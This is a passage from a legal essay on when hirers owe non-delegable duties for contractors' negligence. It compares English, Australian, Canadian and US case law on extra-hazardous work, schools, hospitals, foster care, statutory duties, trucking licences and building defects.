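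The bigger problem is that, under the test, work falls within the exception because it could cause an accident even if everyone takes care, yet the hirer is liable only if the contractor was careless.

Suppose blasting seriously injures somebody in 1 job in 1,000 when the blaster is careful and in 5 jobs in 1,000 when the blaster is careless. For demolition, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 10 in 1,000. Demolition would fail the test, though blasting might pass it. But carelessness adds about 10 injuries per 1,000 demolition jobs and only 4 per 1,000 blasting jobs. If the injuries are equally bad, a duty to see that the contractor is careful would do more good for demolition than for blasting.

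Menon answered that when innocent people face exceptionally serious harm, more defendants should be liable, so that victims are likely to have a real remedy. That is a good reason to consider how serious the harm could be, but it does not explain why the harm must also be unavoidable. A person crushed by a carelessly demolished wall needs compensation as much as one hurt by careless blasting, and the rule gives nothing to someone hurt by careful blasting.

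The test would make more sense as a condition for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. American courts impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and one factor they consider is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. If it can't, a victim who had to prove carelessness would often lose, so strict liability has a purpose. The English courts have in effect attached a similar condition to a duty that still requires proof of carelessness. This keeps the exception small, which may be what they wanted, but it doesn't justify the exception.

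Narrowing it also fits awkwardly with *Bower*. If Esthetix had dug away the soil supporting the neighbours' house, an English court would have held the owners liable. Because the damage came from falling debris, the neighbours could claim only against the contractor. The difference arises because the law has treated support as a special right attached to land since the nineteenth century, but the neighbours could not have controlled the work in either case.

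### Rejecting the category, or keeping it broad

Australia's highest court rejected the category of extra-hazardous work in *Stevens v Brodribb Sawmilling* (1986), where a contractor's carelessness at a logging site caused a log to hit a truck driver. As Ramsey explained in *Biffa*, Justice Mason thought the line between extra-hazardous work and other work was too elusive, and said that the common law normally responds to special danger by demanding more care. This is a sensible account of what the contractor must do, but it does little for the victim if the contractor is bankrupt. A hirer who only has to choose the contractor carefully can meet even a demanding standard and owe the victim nothing.

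Eight years later the same court decided *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), whose facts closely resemble *Biffa*. A port authority in Tasmania was having a building extended, and General Jones kept frozen vegetables in another part of it. Contractors welded near cartons of Isolite, an insulating material that burns fiercely once alight. The cartons caught fire, and the fire ruined the vegetables. The majority held the authority liable for the contractors' carelessness.

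Under their rule, a person in control of premises who brings in a dangerous substance, or carries out or allows a dangerous activity there, owes a non-delegable duty of care to people outside the premises or in another part of the building. An activity is dangerous enough if the likelihood and size of the possible harm would together lead a reasonable person to take special precautions. Welding beside Isolite qualified, even though precautions would have prevented the fire.

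Some scholars thought *Burnie* had revived the category that *Stevens* rejected, but the Singapore High Court found that Australian courts still treat *Stevens* as good law. *Burnie* and *Stevens* are compatible because *Burnie* requires control of premises as well as danger. OT would probably have escaped liability in Australia too, since it did not control any part of the Leicester plant. *AA* focuses on care and control, so it also leaves little room for a duty based on danger alone.

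American law stayed closer to Cockburn. Section 416 of the Second Restatement covers work that the hirer should recognise is likely to create a "peculiar risk" unless somebody takes special precautions. If the contractor carelessly fails to take them, the hirer is liable, even if the contract required them. Section 427 does much the same for a special danger that the hirer knows, or has reason to know, is inherent in the work. A risk is "peculiar" if it comes from the particular job and differs from the ordinary risk of carelessness, even if it is neither rare nor extreme.

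The Restatement's commentary illustrates the difference with lorries. A hirer who has giant logs moved by road may be liable if the contractor fails to secure them, because the load calls for special precautions. The hirer is not liable under § 416 merely because the driver goes too fast, since every driver must avoid excessive speed. This helps explain why victims of ordinary lorry crashes accuse freight brokers of choosing carriers carelessly rather than relying on peculiar risk.

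The table applies the four approaches to two jobs. It leaves out separate duties based on the highway or on ownership of a building.

| Approach | What brings the work within the exception | Welding among dry waste | Stripping tiles above a pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1934 | Special danger in the nature of the work, even if care would make it safe | Yes | Arguable |
| England since *Biffa* | Exceptional danger whatever precautions anyone takes | No | No |
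| Australia | Dangerous activity on premises the defendant controls | Yes, if the defendant controls the premises | Arguable |
| United States | A risk that calls for special precautions | Probably | Probably |

The American approach is more useful because it concerns the precautions that the contractor may fail to take. A householder can foresee that loose tiles above a pavement call for a net, and can ask the roofer about it before work starts. But judges and juries have to decide job by job which precautions are special, so a hirer may not know the answer until after an accident.

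### Why the contractor's own workers usually cannot use it

In *Privette*, hot tar burned Jesus Contreras, an employee of a roofing contractor. If a bucket of tar had fallen on a pedestrian, the pedestrian could have relied on the peculiar-risk rule to hold the contractor's hirer liable. The California Supreme Court held that Contreras could not, because he worked for the contractor.

Kennard's main reason was workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays employees for injuries at work without proof of fault. In return, employees generally cannot sue their employer. Because the insurance covers the injury, a contractor's insolvency matters less to an injured worker than to an injured pedestrian. The hirer has also helped to pay for the insurance, since contractors include its cost in their prices.

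Letting the worker sue the hirer could also make a blameless hirer pay far more than the contractor that caused the accident. If a worker's full damages are $500,000 and workers' compensation pays $150,000, the careless contractor owes nothing more, and the hirer cannot make it reimburse a damages award unless their contract provides for that. In *Toland* (1998), Kennard applied the same reasoning to § 413, which covers hirers who fail to arrange for special precautions, so a worker could not avoid *Privette* by relying on that section instead of § 416.

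The court later put more weight on a second idea, that a hirer presumably hands over responsibility for the workers' safety along with the job. There are two main exceptions. A hirer is liable if it keeps control over part of the work and its use of that control contributes to the injury. A landowner can also be liable for a hazard that the contractor did not know about and could not reasonably have discovered.

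In *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (2021), the court refused to add a third exception. Luis Gonzalez, a professional window cleaner, was working on a skylight at John Mathis's house. He fell from the roof while walking along a narrow strip between a low wall and the edge. He said the surface was slippery and there was no safe way to reach the skylight. The court held that a homeowner is not liable for a hazard the contractor knows about, even if the contractor cannot reasonably guard against it. Gonzalez was responsible for deciding whether he could do the job safely, and he could have turned it down.

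In *Sandoval v. Qualcomm* (2021), the hirer knew more about the danger. Qualcomm hired a contractor to inspect electrical equipment at its San Diego plant, switched off some circuits and told the contractor which ones were still live. After Qualcomm's staff had left, the contractor had a protective panel removed from a live circuit. Martin Sandoval, who worked for a subcontractor, did not know the circuit was live. Electricity arced from the exposed equipment and burned him severely. The jury put 46 percent of the fault on Qualcomm, 45 percent on the contractor and 9 percent on Sandoval.

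The California Supreme Court ruled for Qualcomm. Switching off some of the power before the job did not mean that Qualcomm kept control over how the contractor inspected the equipment. Because Qualcomm had told the contractor about the live circuits, the contractor was responsible for warning the people on site.

The compensation argument is strong when the hirer is a schoolteacher with a leaking roof, but weaker when it is a company like Qualcomm, which knows its own equipment and can afford to station somebody beside it. Workers' compensation does not pay for pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker who can't sue the hirer can lose a great deal. Ha's South Korean study is another reason to doubt that large hirers should owe a contractor's workers so little. It doesn't show that *Privette* was wrong, because the Korean law imposed safety duties on firms before any accident, rather than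 only making them pay damages afterwards.

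## Duties toward people in the hirer's care

*Woodland* is the leading English case on an organisation's duties toward pupils, patients and others in its care. Its facts show how a chain of contractors can leave an injured child with hardly anyone able to pay damages.

### A swimming lesson in Basildon

On 5 July 2000 Annie Woodland, who was ten, went with her class to a public pool in Basildon for their weekly swimming lesson. Essex County Council was responsible for the school, and swimming was part of the curriculum, but the council employed neither the swimming teacher nor the lifeguard. The High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Anor* (2015) describes the arrangements. Beryl Stopford, a former swimming teacher who traded as Direct Swimming Services, had contracts to supply lessons to several local schools. She engaged Paula Burlinson to teach Annie's group and Deborah Maxwell as lifeguard.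 Both were probably self-employed. Three school teachers came too, but their job was to escort the children and supervise them in the changing rooms and at the poolside.

During the lesson Burlinson noticed Annie floating upright in the water. Annie did not respond when Burlinson spoke to her or touched her. She had a cardiac arrest, and the lack of oxygen left her with a serious brain injury.

According to the Court of Appeal's *Annie Rachel Woodland v Essex County Council* (2012), Annie's lawyers gave three reasons why the council should pay: it had chosen Stopford carelessly, it was vicariously liable for the people at the pool, and it owed Annie a non-delegable duty. The first judge left the careless selection claim for trial but struck out the other two, giving 13 reasons for rejecting the non-delegable duty.

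The Court of Appeal agreed with him by two to one. Gilg reports the judges' reasons in *Council not under duty of care to girl injured in contractor's swimming lesson*. Lord Justice Tomlinson thought the only purpose of the appeal was to find a defendant with enough money. He said that if the council were liable for Stopford's staff, it would also be liable when an animal bit a child on a school trip to a properly run zoo, which would probably have a "chilling effect" on schools' willingness to offer such trips. Lord Justice Kitchin pointed out that the school had no pool and no trained lifeguards, so people might reasonably have criticised it if it had not hired a specialist. Lord Justice Laws dissented. He thought a school must ensure that care is taken of a child who is generally in its care and is receiving a service that is part of its mainstream work.

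The school did need a specialist, as Kitchin said, but so did the mine owner in *Wilsons*, who was still liable for the manager's carelessness.

In October 2013 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Sumption reasoned that the school had taken charge of Annie to teach and supervise her. Swimming was part of the teaching, and the school had passed both the lesson and the control of the child to Stopford, so the council's duty to Annie was non-delegable.

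The trial finally took place in 2015, before Justice Blake. Burlinson thought Annie had been in the water for no more than 15 seconds. Blake relied on medical evidence to find that she had been in the water for at least 50 seconds and in difficulty for at least 30 of them, a few feet from her teacher. He held that both Burlinson and Maxwell had been negligent, which meant the council was in breach too.

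Annie's lawyers had never sued Burlinson, because she had no insurance for the accident. A few months before the trial, Stopford's insurer had refused to cover her. Maxwell did have insurance, and the council asked the court to make her reimburse everything it owed Annie. In the High Court's *Woodland v Maxwell & Ors* (2015), Blake ordered Maxwell to contribute only a third, because Burlinson was more to blame. If the damages and costs came to £3 million, Maxwell's insurer would pay £1 million and the council £2 million.

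Oddly, the council's duty ended up helping Maxwell's insurer. English law normally lets a victim recover the whole loss from any one of the people who caused it, so without the council, the insurer would probably have had to pay everything, up to the limit of Maxwell's policy. But nobody knew in 2013 that a judge would find Maxwell, the lifeguard, negligent. If Burlinson alone had been careless and the council had owed no duty, Annie's only good claim would have been against an uninsured swimming teacher.

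### Two hospitals and an Australian school

Sumption took his principle from two English hospital cases that the judges could have decided without it. In *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942), a radiographer employed by a hospital had been negligent. At the time, lawyers doubted that a hospital could be vicariously liable for skilled staff whose work it could not supervise, but the court held that it could be. Lord Greene added, more broadly, that a court should first work out what the hospital undertook to do for the patient. The hospital then cannot escape liability by showing that it got somebody else to do it, even if its board of governors could never have performed the treatment itself.

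In *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), two of the three judges again relied on vicarious liability. Lord Denning, the third, thought the important fact was that the hospital had accepted the patient for treatment. He said a hospital that chose and paid a doctor was liable for the doctor's negligence, whether the doctor was an employee or a visiting consultant.

Neither remark bound later courts. In 2009 the Court of Appeal would still only "assume" that hospitals generally owe patients such a duty, in a passage quoted in Deka Chambers' *Briefing Medical Law December 2021* (2021). Lady Hale explained in *Woodland* that Greene and Denning were trying to get around the old idea that vicarious liability depends on controlling how an employee works. So the hospital's duty, like the mine owner's, began partly as a way around a defect in another rule.

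Australia's highest court applied the idea to schools in *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982). The federal government was responsible for a school in the Australian Capital Territory, but it had arranged for the state of New South Wales to run the school and employ the teachers. When a child was injured on the premises, the court held the federal government liable. Justice Mason said that pupils are immature, inexperienced and inclined to mischief, so a school authority's duty to them should go beyond vicarious liability for its staff. The federal government was liable even though it could not give the teachers orders, because its duty did not depend on their being its employees. In *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003), a majority of the same court accepted that schools owe this duty.

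### The five features

Setting aside the cases about roads and dangerous work, Sumption listed five features that the remaining cases share. All five must be present.

| Feature | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The claimant is a patient or a child, or is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant for some other reason | Most customers and members of the public |
| An existing relationship put the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and implies a positive duty to protect them | Strangers, such as the passer-by hit by the tile |
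| The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses somebody else | A patient who hires a surgeon and separately books a hospital room |
| The defendant delegated an integral part of that duty, along with its custody or care of the claimant | Zoos and museums that children visit with their teachers |
| The contractor was careless in the delegated task itself | Carelessness in some side matter |

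The first two features overlap, because a person in somebody's care usually depends on them. Together they still exclude many people. Low describes a Singapore case in which an employee drowned in a pool owned by his employer, the National University of Singapore. His estate argued that the university could not delegate its duty to provide qualified lifeguards. The judge applied Sumption's list, found most of the features missing and held that the university could delegate the duty. A university does not normally have charge of an adult employee who goes for a swim, even though pools are dangerous for adults too.

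The fourth feature limits schools' liability the most. Sumption said that a school is liable for contractors only when they perform functions that the school has itself taken on, generally in school hours. It is not liable for contractors who run a trip in the holidays. It is also not liable for bus drivers, or for the theatres, zoos and museums to which its staff take the children, because it has not handed over control of the children to any of them. This resolves Tomlinson's zoo example. Lady Hale thought a school might be liable for a bus driver if it had undertaken to provide transport and had put the driver, rather than a teacher, in charge of the pupils.

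Whether a contractor has control can depend on small details. Suppose a museum employee takes half a class into a workshop while the teacher stays with the other half, and a child is cut because the employee left a blade unguarded. The employee had charge of the child much as Burlinson had charge of Annie, so the school may well be liable. If instead a display case falls on a child walking round with the teacher, the school is probably not liable for the museum's carelessness.

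### Doing the work or arranging for it

A defendant who has only promised to arrange a service is not liable for how someone else performs it. Sumption used this distinction to explain three earlier decisions.

In *A v Ministry of Defence* (2004), the ministry had contracted with German hospitals to treat soldiers and their families. An army officer's child sued the ministry over treatment at one of them and lost, because the army had arranged the treatment but had not undertaken to provide it. In *Myton v Woods* (1980), an education authority hired a taxi firm to drive children to and from school. The authority was not liable for the firm's negligence because its statutory duty was only to arrange and pay for the transport. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), a hospital sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory. The hospital was not treating the person concerned, so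 that person was not in its care.

*Farraj* is the easiest of the three to accept. The other two depend on what the defendant had taken on, which in *Myton* turned on the wording of the statute. If the statute had required the authority to "transport" the children, the authority would probably have been liable for the same taxi driver's carelessness.

The hardest case for this distinction is the UK Supreme Court's *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017). The council took a seven-year-old girl into care in 1985 and placed her with two sets of foster parents. One foster mother was violent towards her, and the second foster father sexually abused her. The council was not careless in choosing or supervising either couple. The trial judge found all five of Sumption's features present, but rejected the non-delegable duty because he thought imposing one would not be fair, just and reasonable.

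Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment in the Supreme Court, disapproved of this extra step. The five features are meant to identify the cases in which the duty is fair, so judges don't routinely have to ask again whether it is. (Low had wondered about this in 2015.) But Lord Reed agreed that there was no such duty. He said the question was whether the council had to provide the child's daily care itself or only arrange and monitor it.

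He gave three main reasons for the second answer. Under the governing statute, a council could "discharge" its duty to accommodate a child by placing the child with foster parents, so the placement performed the duty and did not delegate it. Detailed regulations required councils to approve, visit and inspect foster homes, which would have been largely unnecessary if councils were responsible for everything that went wrong there. The statute also let councils send children to stay with their own relatives. If a council were liable for a grandmother's carelessness, it might refuse a visit that would be good for the child.

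The argument about relatives is a good reason not to make councils liable for what a grandmother does, but a weaker one when councils recruit, train and pay the carers. The first foster couple usually looked after many children at once and received a higher allowance than ordinary foster parents. The court could have limited the duty to carers of that kind, so the wording of the statute is a stronger ground for the decision.

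The court still held, by four to one, that the council was vicariously liable for the foster parents. Reed said they had no independent business and provided care as "an integral part" of the way the council organised its services for children. It is awkward to hold both that the council only arranged daily care and that the people giving it were part of its own organisation. Reed can be defended by saying that the first point is about what the statute required and the second is about how the council chose to work. But the fourth feature also requires the delegated work to be integral to the defendant's duty, so the two questions are closer than his judgment suggests.

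### The dentist who said he ran a booking service

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite results in *Iris Hughes v Rajendra Rattan* (2022). Rattan owned a dental practice in Kent. Hughes was a patient there from 2009 to 2015, though Rattan never treated her. She alleged that four dentists had been negligent, three of whom were self-employed. Rattan replied that his practice had undertaken only to arrange treatment by those three. According to Insurance Times' *The Dental Law Partnership has campaigned for two decades*, practices had often defended such claims by saying that they only provided premises, while the dentists relied on indemnity cover that its provider could withdraw.

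Lord Justice Bean held that Rattan owed Hughes a non-delegable duty. Her treatment plan named him, and nobody else, as the provider of the treatment. The self-employed dentists had also agreed not to treat recent "patients of the Practice" in the area for two years after leaving, including patients they had never met. This restriction protected the practice's business by treating the patients as its own, so the practice could hardly deny that they were its patients when one of them sued. Hughes could ask for a particular dentist, but Bean thought this gave her no control over how Rattan met his obligations.

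But Rattan was not vicariously liable for the three dentists. They chose their own hours, could work for other practices and made their own clinical decisions. Bean reached this conclusion "with some hesitation", because the dentists would have looked like part of the practice to anyone who had not read their contracts. No court had yet decided whether the dentists had been negligent, so he was deciding only who would be responsible if they had been.

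*Armes* and *Hughes v Rattan* support the view that the two kinds of liability are separate. Nottinghamshire had a closer relationship than Rattan with the people who did the harm, but Rattan had a clearer undertaking to the person who suffered it. The cases also show that a victim's claim can depend heavily on documents the victim has probably never read, such as a 1980 statute or a dentist's contract.

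### Canada and Louisiana

Canadian judges also look closely at the statute, which can favour people who are not especially vulnerable. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lewis et al. v. British Columbia* (1997), a provincial ministry hired a contractor to remove rocks from a cliff above a highway. The contractor carelessly left some sticking out, and one fell through a driver's windscreen and killed him. The court relied on the wording of the highway statutes and on policy to hold that the province owed road users a non-delegable duty.

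*KLB v British Columbia* (2003) concerned children who were abused in foster homes. According to Thompson Rivers University's *K.L.B v. B.C*, the court found that the government had itself been negligent, but was not vicariously liable for the foster parents and had not breached a non-delegable duty. Chief Justice McLachlin made the point about detailed regulations that Reed later borrowed in *Armes*.

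In British Columbia, a motorist could rely on a non-delegable duty but a child in state care could not. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these duties exist to protect the vulnerable. The driver in *Lewis v British Columbia* was not in the ministry's care and had no closer relationship with it than any other road user. The difference makes more sense if the duty depends mainly on what the legislature gave each public body to do, which was to maintain roads in one case and to place and supervise children in the other.

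In *Charlene Miller v. Matthew & Shirley Martin* (2003), the Supreme Court of Louisiana reached the opposite conclusion about foster children. It held, with two judges dissenting, that a state department with legal custody of a child owes the child a duty of care and protection that it cannot delegate. The court based this duty on custody, while the British and Canadian courts looked to the tasks that the statute assigned. Custody is closer to what Sumption seemed to have in mind in *Woodland*, and it is easier to explain to a child whom the state has removed from home.

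### Whether public services can afford it

Sumption relied on the list of features, and on the limits to what schools take on, to keep the exception from displacing the general rule. Another objection is that liability would leave public bodies with less to spend on services. He replied that the law has long protected people who depend heavily on others, and that parents have little choice, because the law obliges them to send their children to school and they generally know nothing about the contractors a school uses. He also drew a comparison with fee-paying schools, and noted that councils had earlier been vicariously liable for their own staff.

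The last point is the strongest, because it means that *Woodland* mostly restored a liability that outsourcing had removed. If the service was cheaper because the contractor had too little insurance, part of the saving came at the expense of injured children. This weakens any objection a council could make that it outsourced partly to save money.

None of these replies shows whether schools would cancel swimming lessons, and Tomlinson said only that he thought a chilling effect was likely. Suppose a county with 500 schools has one near-drowning caused by carelessness every 20 years, and each costs £5 million. That is £250,000 a year, or £500 a school, before the council recovers anything from the contractor. Most schools would probably keep the lessons. The cost could be much higher for abuse in foster care. The trial judge in *Armes* worried that compensating past victims would use up money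 needed for children now, but the Supreme Court still held the council vicariously liable.

Councils can also protect themselves by contract. The Law Gazette's *When responsibility cannot be contracted out* advised them after *Woodland* to get robust indemnities from their contractors. This is sensible, but an indemnity from somebody like Stopford is worth little if the insurer refuses to pay. A council that wants protection therefore has to check the contractor's insurance policy, which it can do much more easily than a ten-year-old or her parents can.

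### Vulnerability, control and labels

It is still unclear how vulnerable a claimant must be. Hughes was an adult who could have gone to another dentist, and Bean held that anyone receiving dental treatment counts as a patient. He left open whether someone who only gets advice also counts. That person may depend just as heavily on the dentist's skill, for example to notice a tumour.

The amount of control needed is just as uncertain. Sumption called control over the claimant essential, and a school plainly has it. A dental practice controls little except what happens in the chair, and even there the patient can leave. Bean found "an element of control" but did not say what it consisted of. If so little is enough, the requirement excludes hardly anyone receiving treatment.

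*Hughes v Rattan* suggests that an organisation cannot avoid the duty merely by calling itself an arranger. A practice would have a much better defence if it also changed the facts, by naming the treating dentist on every form, letting patients pay that dentist directly and allowing dentists to take their patients when they leave. But the practice would lose much of its value, which should discourage most owners from becoming arrangers just to avoid being sued.

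Public bodies have less freedom to choose, because a statute usually defines their task. If legislation makes one body responsible for every aspect of a person's imprisonment, including medical care, a court will probably find a non-delegable duty, according to Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021). But responsibility for prisoners' health care in England had moved from the prison service to local health trusts, so a prisoner may have to sue a different body from the one detaining them. Councils' liability for care in private homes is also uncertain. Garden Court Chambers' *Local Authority Liability in Negligence* reads *Woodland* as foreshadowing such liability, and Sumption did mention care-home residents as an example. *Armes* suggests that a council would not be liable if its statutory task is only to find the resident a place.

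A more recent English decision shows that even a duty to arrange care can be non-delegable. Local Government Lawyer's *Integrated care board breached duty to provide lawful health care plan* describes a dispute over a child's care that began in 2023, after the provider had trouble finding carers. The judge held that the local health board had an "absolute and non-delegable duty" to arrange the health care specified for the child. The case was not a claim for damages, so it doesn't make the board liable for a careless nurse, but a board with that duty cannot excuse a failure to arrange care on the ground that it left the task to somebody else.

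## Duties fixed by statute, licence or regulation

The health board's duty to the child came from fairly explicit legislation. Most statutes are less explicit. They require somebody to do something, or allow it on conditions, but have no provision on contractors, so a court has to decide whether hiring a good contractor is enough.

English judges faced this problem in cases about railways and sewers. In *Hole v Sittingbourne Railway* (1861), an Act of Parliament had let a railway company build an opening bridge over a navigable channel, provided the bridge did not delay ships for longer than trains needed to cross. The company's contractor built the bridge so badly that it would not open, and a ship could not get through. The court held the company liable for the delay. Because Parliament had authorised the company, not the contractor, to build the bridge, the company had to meet the condition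 attached to that permission. Lord Blackburn cited *Hole* first among his authorities in *Dalton*, in the passage that Sumption quotes.

In *Hardaker v Idle District Council* (1896), a council used its statutory powers to have a contractor lay a sewer. The contractor broke a gas pipe, and gas leaked into a nearby house and exploded. The council was liable. Lord Justice Lindley said that a hirer is liable if its contractor fails to perform the hirer's own duty, but not for the contractor's "collateral" negligence. The council's duty when it dug up the street included protecting the pipes. Lindley added that a hirer is liable for a failure to perform its duty "whether the failure is attributable to negligence or not". That sounds more like a guarantee than a duty to ensure care, but he didn't need to go so far, because the contractor had been careless.

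### Reading the words

One explanation of these cases is that the statute gives conditional permission for what would otherwise be a nuisance. Robert Stevens, an Oxford legal scholar, argues that the legislature can make that permission depend on careful work by the council or its contractor, and that the scope of the permission is purely a question of statutory interpretation. A message in the archive of ODG, an email list for private-law scholars, explains *Hardaker* and the English highway cases this way. On this view, if the contractor is careless, the permission no longer covers the work, and the council is liable as if it had never had permission.

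This explains the highway cases better than any earlier relationship between a council and a pedestrian does. But few statutes specify whose care the permission depends on, so courts still have to decide.

Whether a body is liable for its contractor's negligence can depend heavily on the verb in the statute. In *Leichhardt*, where Montgomery fell through the carpet, the statute provided that a roads authority "may carry out road work". Chief Justice Gleeson of the High Court of Australia thought it would be absurd to read this as requiring councils to use only their own staff, and he found no sign that the legislature wanted councils to answer for every careless workman. The council had to take reasonable care itself, which could include checking the contractor's plans and supervising the job. In *Lewis v British Columbia*, where the rock fell on the driver, the statute put the contractor's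 work under the ministry's control and required the ministry to direct it. Gleeson noted that the Canadian judges had attached importance to this. A duty only to "arrange" transport, as in *Myton*, suggests that the body is not liable for the contractor's negligence.

Under § 424 of the Second Restatement, someone required by statute or regulation to provide particular safeguards is liable if a contractor fails to provide them, but only to the people the requirement is meant to protect. Suppose a regulation requires anyone who orders roof work to provide a rail along the edge to stop workers falling, and a householder's roofer leaves it out. A worker who falls is in the protected group. If a tile slides through the gap and hits a passer-by, the householder can argue that the regulation was not meant to protect pedestrians, and the passer-by may need a different ground for the claim.

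### A careful driver with bad brakes

Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she pulled up behind Kathleen Maloney, who was waiting at the lights in a left-turn lane, and the cars collided. About three months earlier, a mechanic named Peter Evanchik had overhauled the brakes and fitted a hydraulic hose badly, so that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. He had also inspected and repaired the car after another collision two weeks before the crash, without touching the brakes. A mechanic who looked at the hose would have seen the wear, but Rath had no reason to suspect it.

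California's Vehicle Code required motorists to keep their brakes "in good working order". As the Supreme Court of California explained in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968) and later cases, breaking a safety statute creates a presumption of negligence if the victim belongs to the class the statute protects. A driver can rebut the presumption by showing that she did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Rath, the driver, did so and won at trial. On appeal, Maloney argued that Rath should be strictly liable for the brakes or, alternatively, that she could not delegate the duty to maintain them.

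Chief Justice Traynor rejected strict liability. He admitted that it would have been simple to apply to these facts, but he worried about later cases. For example, a pedestrian might stumble on a broken pavement, causing a driver with the right of way to swerve across the centre line and hit an oncoming car that was speeding. Negligence law already had rules for deciding who was liable to whom in such a case, but strict liability would need new ones. Traynor thought that only the legislature could write them without years of confusion and delayed payments.

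A non-delegable duty avoided the difficulty because it still required that somebody's negligence had injured the victim. Evanchik had been negligent, so Rath was liable. Traynor relied on § 424 and on § 423, which covers activities that threaten serious injury unless somebody maintains the equipment carefully. He reasoned that the owner benefits most from the car, chooses the garage, can insist on one able to pay damages and can demand an indemnity from it. The owner's insurance also spreads the cost. The court ruled for Maloney by six to one and ordered a new trial limited to the amount of damages.

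The indemnity reason is weak, because very few motorists have ever asked a garage for one. Insurance is a stronger reason, since a driver who already has liability cover needs no separate policy for the mechanic's mistakes. The statute contributed less than the opinion suggests, because the result depended on two choices by the court, both sensible. Read literally, the statute required working brakes, but Traynor declined to enforce it as a guarantee. He then extended the milder duty of care to cover the mechanic's work, though the brake provisions he quoted concerned the car's condition, not who repaired it.

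The rule can also require a car owner to prove that neither he nor his mechanics were negligent. In *Clark v. Dziabas*, decided alongside *Maloney*, a brake line had burst where somebody had soldered it. An expert called the soldering "very amateurish", but there was no evidence of who had done it or when. The Supreme Court of California (1968) reversed a judgment for the owner but gave him another chance to defend himself. If he could show that the defect was there before he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection since then would have revealed it, neither he nor his mechanics would have been negligent, and he would not have broken the duty.

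### Trucking companies and their licences

Anyone who drives a car must have working brakes. Other duties apply only to people who hold a particular licence, and courts have been reluctant to let them pass those duties to someone without one.

California Motor Transport held a state licence as a highway common carrier, a company that hauls freight for the public. It hired Leo Murphy to take a load from Los Angeles to Oakland. Murphy's son James, who worked for him, drove the truck into the back of a car and seriously injured the people in it. A jury awarded five of them a total of $35,500. The company argued that Murphy was an independent contractor.

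In *Eli v. Murphy* (1952), the Supreme Court of California held a highway carrier liable for the negligence of a contractor hauling its freight. Justice Traynor's opinion started from § 428 of the original Restatement, under which a business that needs a public franchise and exposes others to an unreasonable risk is liable for its contractors' negligence. Hauling freight on highways was risky, and the legislature had put these carriers under a commission with power to make safety rules. Those rules would be much less effective if a carrier could hand its loads to contractors it did not control. If the carrier also avoided liability for their accidents, it would have less reason to supervise them, and injured people could not recover from the company the state had licensed.

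Traynor distinguished an earlier case about contract carriers, which could get permits as of right and were not subject to the same safety rules. In *Gilbert v. Rogers*, the California Court of Appeal was not persuaded by the distinction. All three classes of carrier had to obey safety rules and provide security for damages, so there seemed to be good reason to treat them alike. But the court acknowledged that *Eli* had left the distinction in place.

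Under the broader modern test, as stated by the California Court of Appeal in *Vargas v. FMI, Inc* (2015), a carrier is liable for its contractor's negligence if the activity requires a public franchise or authority and involves possible danger to the public. FMI, a federally licensed carrier, had argued that *Privette* protected it from liability for a driver hired by its contractor. The trial judge agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed. The licence requirement can still leave gaps, because federal law has exempted some loads, such as frozen poultry, from registration, even though trucks carrying them are as dangerous to other drivers as any other trucks of the same weight.

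Federal leasing rules deal more directly with the owner-driver, who leases a truck to a carrier that has federal operating authority and drives it on the carrier's behalf. Under the eCFR's *§ 376.12 Lease requirements*, the written lease must give the carrier "exclusive possession, control, and use" of the truck, and the carrier must accept "complete responsibility" for operating it as long as the lease lasts. The lease must also state the carrier's legal obligation to maintain insurance to protect the public.

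The same regulation leaves open whether the driver is an employee or an independent contractor, so the carrier cannot avoid responsibility for the truck by winning an argument about the driver's employment status. But the regulation governs what goes into the lease and has no provision on claims by crash victims. A court must still decide what "complete responsibility" covers, for example whether it includes a crash while the driver is on a private errand. These leasing duties also do not apply to freight brokers.

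### *Pafburn* and the defective apartments

New South Wales created a duty of this kind for buildings in 2020, after serious structural damage had forced residents out of two Sydney towers, Opal Tower in 2018 and Mascot Towers in 2019. Later buyers could get little help from the courts, because Australia's highest court had decided in 2014 that the builder of a block of serviced apartments owed later owners no duty of care over hidden defects.

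The Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020 requires anyone who "carries out construction work" to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects. They owe this duty to present and later owners. Construction work includes designing, building, supplying materials, and supervising or having "substantive control" over other people's work. Under section 39, a person who owes the duty is "not entitled to delegate that duty". Section 40 prevents anyone from contracting out of it.

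The High Court of Australia's *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* (2024) concerned a residential block in North Sydney. The developer, Madarina, owned the land and hired its parent company, Pafburn, to build on it. The owners corporation, which holds the common property for the flat owners, sued both companies over alleged defects. The companies replied that others were partly to blame, namely the waterproofing subcontractors, the firms that made, supplied or installed the aluminium panels, the architect, the certifier who approved the work and the local council.

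The two companies wanted to use the state's proportionate liability scheme, under which each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of an economic loss. Suppose repairs cost $10 million, and a court puts 30 percent of the responsibility on the builder, 20 percent on the architect and 50 percent on a waterproofing firm that is now insolvent. Under the scheme, the builder owes $3 million and the architect $2 million, and the flat owners bear the other $5 million. If the scheme doesn't apply, the builder owes the whole $10 million but can try to recover part of it from the architect.

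Four of the seven judges held that the scheme did not help Madarina or Pafburn. They read section 39 as creating a non-delegable duty in the usual common-law sense, so section 5Q of the *Civil Liability Act* applied. That section equates the extent of liability for breaching such a duty with vicarious liability. The liability therefore could not be divided between the companies and the people to whom they had entrusted the work, and naming the subcontractors could not reduce what the companies owed.

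The scope of the duty depends on the person's role. A plumber owes it for defects arising from the plumbing, and someone who supervises only the foundations owes it for the foundations. The owners alleged that Madarina supervised the construction of the whole building and that Pafburn carried it out. If this was proved, both companies' duties would extend to the whole building. The companies argued that a supervisor has a duty only to supervise carefully, but the majority thought this ignored section 39.

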